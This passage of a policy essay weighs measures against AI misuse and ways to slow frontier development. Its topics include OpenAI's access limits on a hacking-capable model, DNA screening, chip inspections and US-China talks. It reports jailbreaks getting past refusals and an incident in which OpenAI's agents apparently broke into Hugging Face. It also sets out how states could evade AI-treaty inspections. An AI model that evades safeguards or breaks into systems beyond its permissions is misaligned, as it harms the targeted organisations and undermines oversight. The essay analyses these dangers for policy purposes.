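Toner distinguishes between two policy targets. A government can track the most advanced AI by watching the few companies able to pay for it. But stopping a novice from hacking a power grid requires controlling a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper every year. That capability may require a world-class computing cluster at first and run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more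 and more people and would still miss more and more bombs.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an **adaptation buffer**, and wants governments to use it to prepare defences. For hacking, that could mean training the people who run power and water systems, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For disease, she suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, faster vaccine production, protective equipment and better monitoring. She says she isn't an expert in either field and that these are sketches of what experts might recommend.

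Toner supports delaying the public release of new models, since this lengthens the buffer, and she wants better forecasts so that defenders can start sooner. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the related argument that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

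The buffer may be too short. A lag of four to seven months is long enough to patch a lot of software, but not to rebuild a hospital's computer systems or stockpile vaccines. Slow defences like these must mostly be prepared before the capability appears, so Toner's plan depends heavily on governments acting on forecasts. She concedes that adaptation might fail if AI advances very fast and brings several new threats within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less hopeful that people could adapt to AI systems that escape control.

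### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how access restriction works in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra wrote a web page that gave it control of a computer when a hardened browser opened the page.

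OpenAI planned to give the public a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. At first only a small group of testers could use the full abilities, and vetted defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests, added automated filters that look for misuse, and set stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts aren't independent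 in practice, but refusals alone won't stop a patient attacker. The filters might catch the attempts, or OpenAI might ban the account.

Strict refusals also hinder defenders, who need to find the same flaws as attackers. When OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of Sol in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had complained about high refusal rates. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

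A company that restricts access to a model also decides who can use it to defend themselves. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue and declined to name the companies with full access. OpenAI may have chosen well, but outsiders can't check. A small water company needs protection as much as a large bank does, even if only the bank has access.

OpenAI slowed some development after the Hugging Face incident. It paused certain training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, mainly to make its training environments more secure. This addressed the danger of a model acting on its own more than the danger of misuse, for which OpenAI relied on refusals, filters and limited access. These safeguards protect people only until someone publishes a comparable model. Epoch estimates that this takes six to seven months for hacking, which would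 be around March 2027.

### Keeping chips and models from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose something closer to what Toner opposes. Since threats work badly against terrorists, they want governments to limit what terrorists are able to do. They suggest three kinds of control, modelled on those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons:

- **Compute security.** Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, helped by tamper-evident cameras, and chips could report their own location.
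- **Information security.** Developers would protect model weights from theft.
- **AI security.** Developers would build in safeguards that detect and refuse malicious use, and check who their customers are.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that controlling chips works because capability depends so closely on computing power. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance. This supports using chip controls to stop terrorists from training a frontier model, though hardly any could afford to do so anyway. Chip controls do much less to stop them from running a model that somebody else trained and published. Toner accepts that export controls can limit how many organisations build the largest clusters, but considers them useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

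Tracking large clusters is therefore more useful for dealing with rival states than with lone attackers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls, which had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, have required decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and sometimes military confrontation.

Protecting model weights is easier to justify. It places no burden on ordinary users, and every access restriction depends on it, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters. In August, before it had decided Astra's rating, OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of its most capable models' weights. But securing one developer's weights doesn't prevent misuse if another developer releases similar weights publicly.

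A government could forbid developers from publishing model weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A rule on publication has to be in place before the release. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risks but leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web. This gap is odd because a developer can correct a mistake with a closed model but not with an open one.

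Limits on open models would also do harm. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are more dangerous than the models, because open models are cheaper and easier to adapt, and they keep a government or a few companies from controlling what people can use. This is a good argument against banning open models in general, but a weaker one against testing the most capable ones before release and withholding those that are very good at building attacks. That policy would leave nearly all open models unrestricted.

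### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens, check the customer and refuse anything dangerous. Toner mentions such screening with approval, as do Hendrycks and colleagues.

Screening has the great advantage of working no matter which AI model the buyer used, if any. The release of a Chinese open-weight model doesn't weaken it, and it can stop a trained biologist who never needed AI. It also places no burden on AI users.

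Screening alone would have to stop about six of every seven otherwise successful attacks to cancel out the effect of AI, which raises Righetti's estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. Stopping half would still lower the chance to roughly 0.5%, a larger reduction than most of the AI measures could reliably achieve.

Screening also misses a good deal. An attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen, so governments need nearly every supplier to take part. Checking orders against a list of known pathogens may miss a new one designed with AI. Screening wouldn't have stopped the anthrax letters if the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins, who already worked with the bacteria, sent them. It also wouldn't have stopped Aum's sarin attacks, and it can't stop hackers, who don't need to order anything.

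| Measure | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Everyone, including thieves and insiders, from getting a new capability for a time | Existing models and developers who don't slow |
| Release delay | Public use and copying of the finished model | Theft, and developers who get there by themselves |
| Access restriction | Most misuse of the developer's own service | Jailbreaks, approved users who turn out to be dangerous, and open copies |
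| Securing model weights | Theft of the model | Misuse by paying customers, and training on the model's outputs |
| Limits on open-weight release | New free copies without safeguards | Copies people already have, and releases in other countries |
| DNA-order screening | Purchases of dangerous DNA, with or without AI | Hacking, chemical weapons, and pathogens the attacker already has |

Slower development applies to the most people, but it can miss some of the most relevant tools. In *Risky Business*, NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that specialised models for designing proteins or other biological parts need far less computing power than general ones. A limit on the largest training runs would not affect them. NTI considers a general halt neither politically feasible nor desirable, and would rather have these tools screen requests and be available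 only to legitimate users.

### What slowing would lose

A cautious comparison of lives lost and saved shows that the fourth premise is hard to meet. If AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, as in Righetti's scenario, cutting the period of exposure by six months would save about 6,000 lives on average. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If frontier AI would eventually prevent just 1% of those deaths, a six-month delay would cause about 300,000 more deaths. On these figures, slowing all development to prevent such attacks is worthwhile only if AI would prevent fewer than one death in 5,000.

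The 1% figure is invented, and a six-month delay to AI might delay new medicines by much less, since clinical trials take years regardless. Righetti's figures also leave out hacking and the worst plagues. A 0.01% annual chance of a plague that killed everybody would add 800,000 expected deaths a year and reverse the result. So the misuse argument for slowing all frontier development depends largely on how likely someone thinks an extreme catastrophe is. Restricting access can be justified at a lower estimate, because a developer can refuse to help with pathogens and still help with most medical research.

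*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) disputes the view that AI should advance faster so that it can protect everyone from engineered disease. Its author believes that nobody yet knows enough to make a plague that would kill everyone, and that AI will bring that knowledge closer by speeding up biology in general. A model that refuses to help with weapons doesn't solve the problem, because scientists can't advance the whole field without also learning the dangerous parts. A century of progress in ten years would also leave governments much less time to respond.

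One commenter objected to the assumption that AI would speed up biology but not the work of managing its dangers, and added that even a short lead is enough to patch the flaws an AI can find. Another thought defence would probably win in software but was far less confident about biology, and complained that countries had made few big investments in air filtering or sewage monitoring since COVID-19. A third suggested steering AI towards monitoring and defence instead of just speeding up or slowing down its development.

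Faster research can shorten the period when attackers can make such a plague but the defence isn't ready. Suppose that at today's pace, attackers need ten more years of research. The defence needs 15 years of research, followed by five years of construction and testing that AI can't hasten. People are then exposed for ten years, from year 10 to year 20. If AI doubles the speed of all research, attackers succeed in year 5 and the defence is ready in year 12.5, which cuts the exposure to seven and a half years.

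Now suppose scientists already know how to build the defence, but building it takes 12 years. At today's pace, the plague becomes possible in year 10, so people are exposed for two years. If research moves twice as fast, the plague becomes possible in year 5, but the defence still isn't ready until year 12, so people are exposed for seven years. Faster AI therefore shortens the exposure only when the defence needs more research than the attack does.

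A drug that works against many unrelated viruses may well fit the first case. Air filters, masks and sewage monitoring fit the second, because people know how to make them but mostly haven't built enough. Slower AI development would help with these, but only if governments started building them.

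## Whether an agreement between rivals changes the answer

The objection that China would overtake a slower America is much weaker if China slows down too. But America would have to know that China had slowed. If China secretly carried on, America could be worse off than if it had openly slowed alone, because it wouldn't realise that it needed to speed up again. China, which is already behind, would have the same problem with an American promise.

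Inspections make each country more likely to keep to an agreement. They also limit how much a country loses if its rival breaks the agreement, so slowing makes sense with less trust between them.

### What inspectors could see

| What an agreement could limit | How the other side could check | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | Spread the chips over many small sites |
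| Chip stocks | Factory and sales records, counts on site | Use smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Training runs | Records kept on the chips themselves | Use undeclared chips, or disguise training as customer use |
| Released models | Tests that anyone can run | Keep the best model secret |
| Rented computing power | The owner's customer records | Rent through front companies |
| Algorithms | Interviews, defectors and spies | Say nothing |

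Large data centres are the easiest to find. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, and its cooling equipment and power lines show up on satellite images. Chips are harder to count. Governments could register each new chip as it left the factory, since only a few factories make the best ones, but many unregistered chips are already in use. Even on Epoch AI's lowest estimate, smuggled chips make up about a tenth of China's supply.

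Inspectors who had counted every chip in a building would still need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer for records of the training run, and repeat small parts of the run to check the records. If 1% of the chips were working on a forbidden model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips.

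This does nothing about chips that inspectors don't know exist. Reinforcement learning is also hard to recognise from outside, because a model producing huge numbers of practice answers can look much like one answering customers.

Chinese companies may rent servers in other countries, such as Malaysia, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need help from the servers' owners. America has some influence over these owners because it controls who may buy the chips they use. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China has no similar way to learn what American companies do in their data centres abroad.

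Better algorithms leave almost no physical trace, and they steadily weaken any limit on chips. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a country had stayed within its limit on computing power while its models kept improving.

### How long a violation has to stay hidden

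The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. Nobody has agreed on equivalent figures for AI, but the estimates of America's lead allow a rough calculation.

Suppose America is seven months ahead and keeps to an agreement, while China secretly uses a tenth of its computing power to continue developing frontier models. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, so China would work at about 32% of its normal speed. If the agreement is a full pause, China would need about 22 months to catch up.

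If the agreement only halves the pace, it lets each country use a quarter of its computing power. If China secretly uses another tenth, its total rises from 25% to 35% and its speed from 50% to 59%. China then gains less than three days a month on America and needs more than six years to catch up. The last column of the table assumes that inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering the violation each month.

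| Agreement | Months for China to draw level | Chance that it gets there undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Half pace | 76 | Less than 0.1% |
| Pause | 22 | 10% |
| Pause, but AI makes the hidden research four times as fast | 5.5 | 56% |

An agreement to slow down modestly can work even with fairly poor inspections. A pause needs better ones, because the same secret project matters more when everyone else has stopped. Automated research is the main danger to both kinds of agreement, because inspectors who would usually catch a human-run project in time would more often than not miss one that AI had made four times faster.

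China would need to detect cheating sooner than America would. If America cheated in the same way during a pause, its lead would grow from seven months to ten in less than ten months. Chinese inspectors with a 10% chance of detecting the cheating each month would have a 37% chance of missing it throughout that period. An agreement that gave each side equal access could therefore seem unfair to China.

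Detection also has to lead to a response. A government that finds hidden chips could need months to persuade its allies that the evidence is sound and to get its own developers working again. If it has no inspectors, it may threaten to sabotage its rival's projects instead.

### Two treaties between rivals

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then greatly expanded its own programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989,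 and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

This is strong evidence that a great power will break a promise that nobody can check. The least ambitious proposal for global cooperation in Amodei's plan is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids governments to make such weapons, so a new ban would add little without inspections.

An AI agreement would be easier to police than the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons program, Biopreparat, because a weapons laboratory looks like a vaccine laboratory, whereas a frontier training run needs a vast amount of electricity. But the Soviet violation did little military harm to America, which still had nuclear weapons and had given up its biological weapons in 1969 partly because President Nixon thought they had little military use. A rival's secret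 lead in AI might do far more harm, so 17 years of suspicion without proof would be much harder to accept.

In 2001 America rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies could raise the same objection to inspectors examining their training runs.

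The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is more encouraging. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 could keep them. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a commitment from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. America and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together during the Cold War because both feared a world with many nuclear states. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built weapons, but the treaty probably helped to keep the number low.

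The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not slow the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. After it took effect in 1970, the world's nuclear arsenals grew for another 16 years, to about 70,000 warheads. The treaty is therefore a poor precedent for a joint slowdown, but a better one for keeping dangerous capabilities from others. AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear weapons, because bomb-grade uranium is scarce and difficult to make, while anyone can copy a published model in minutes. Nearly all countries also want better AI, whereas few had a commercial reason to want nuclear weapons.

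### What Beijing has said

China's foreign ministry responded angrily to Amodei's first essay in September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Beijing also said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world and asked for tighter chip controls, so the anger is unsurprising. Guo's complaint was about how Amodei had portrayed China, so it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a limit that bound both countries.

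Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, thinks Beijing would see little reason to agree to a slowdown. Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself, but they are short of computing power and progress is slower, so they believe runaway improvement is a long way off. Officials seem to share this view and worry more about chatbots that discuss Tiananmen Square, create emotional dependence or help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. Chinese companies are also trying to catch up, and an equal slowdown would keep them behind.

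Chan sees some signs of change. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the head of China's main security agency warned that AI-led attacks could threaten critical infrastructure. State media covered the Hugging Face incident widely. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in July, and a senior official at the internet regulator later spoke of "extreme loss of control". Officials who see runaway AI as an American failure may decide that only America needs to slow down, but they can no longer easily dismiss the danger as science fiction.

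Several prominent Chinese scientists have called for limits on AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in calling for "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At a later meeting in Venice, the group asked governments to fund research on verification. The Chinese scientists advise their government but don't decide its policy.

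If Chan is right, Beijing might find a ban on unsupervised self-improvement easier to accept than a general slowdown. The ban would restrict something Chinese companies think is distant and American companies are already pursuing, while a cap on all training would interrupt Chinese companies' attempt to catch up. America could offer China better chips in exchange for agreeing to such a cap, but those chips would also make it easier for China to cheat. The offer may not tempt China much either. Bessent said there was "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

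### Keeping capabilities from terrorists

The US and Chinese governments both say they want to keep AI from terrorists. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. In September 2026 Bessent said he hoped the two countries could agree protocols on risks including non-state actors and runaway agents, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

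Rivals have agreed before to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and they did not have to agree on the size of their own arsenals first. In 2004 the UN Security Council, with America, China and Russia all in favour, adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors and to control the materials for making them. Many countries have been slow to carry it out.

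A similar agreement on AI could require each government to test before release whether open-weight models help people make biological weapons, make companies screen DNA orders, and warn the other if thieves stole a dangerous model. It would be easier to police than a slowdown, because anyone can test a published model. Governments would also be less tempted to cheat, since secretly training a better model may give a country power over its rival, while helping strangers start an epidemic gains it very little. A developer might still gain customers by skipping the tests.

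China already has some of the means to enforce an agreement. Chan writes that developers there must register most new public-facing models and pass a set of tests, so officials could add a test for biological weapons. America's reviews are voluntary and exclude open-weight models.

America and China would find it harder to agree on hacking, since each hacks the other and neither wants to reveal which software flaws it knows about. They also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 America removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that China blames for attacks, from one of its terrorist lists because it saw no credible evidence that the group still existed. An agreement that covered particular AI capabilities, such as help with making a virus, would avoid some of this disagreement.

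None of this requires America and China to move at the same pace, although faster progress would leave less time for each test. An agreement between them wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, so it would be most useful while the two countries lead by a wide margin.

### The talks in the autumn of 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed in September to set up a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency line for incidents. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

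Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. But both governments then confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, in which the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised one "in November". Both said the talks would cover the risks and benefits of AI, but neither mentioned slowing its development.

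Treasury and trade officials have run the process. In October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet, and its spokesperson told him to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Treasury and trade officials are powerful sponsors, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt the dialogue.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

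The governments may also have little to report. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. China has stricter rules, but several agencies share oversight and none specialises in AI safety. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. Each country could start by requiring its own developers to report incidents, without waiting for the other to act.

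Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included the understanding. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry referred generally to keeping AI under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems. President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would be broader. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

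Trump's own position is unclear. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails", and that he told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations". Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that America must stay ahead.

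The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of the dialogue, so whether it took place is unclear. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The channel could still be useful. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered an attack. But agreeing to take such calls is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into a data centre in Texas.

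### A joint laboratory or a prohibition

Some people want to end the competition instead of slowing both rivals. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium", a single international laboratory that would build the most advanced AI while its members banned such work everywhere else. Each member country would have its own scientists there, which would be a better check than inspections, and people could still benefit from what the laboratory made.

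The main objection to a joint AI laboratory is that rivals would have to share what they most want to keep from each other. If American companies brought their best methods, China would immediately gain about seven months. Either government could later leave with those methods, and perhaps a stolen copy of the model, and continue alone. America, China and Russia already share one laboratory as partners in ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, but it is many years behind schedule and none of them expects it to provide a decisive military advantage. A joint AI laboratory would also need almost all the inspections that a joint slowdown would, to make sure that nobody was building a rival to it.

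A prohibition would let each country keep its secrets. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, VOA reported.

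The main objection to a prohibition is that it gets harder to enforce every year. Nobody knows exactly how much computing power superintelligence would need, so a ban would have to forbid training well below the dangerous level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would cap training at 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The treaty would also require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. That threshold makes sense because 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the cap, but inspectors would have to find groups of chips small enough to fit in a cupboard. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would be even harder to police.

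If a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips today and algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch estimated, it would need about 35,000 chips after a year, 12,500 after two years and 1,600 after four. Restrictions on research might slow this decline, but they would have to work in every country with good computer scientists. Satellites could help to enforce a joint halt for the first year or two. A permanent ban would eventually depend on finding small groups of chips and monitoring researchers. This could be very difficult, since the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.
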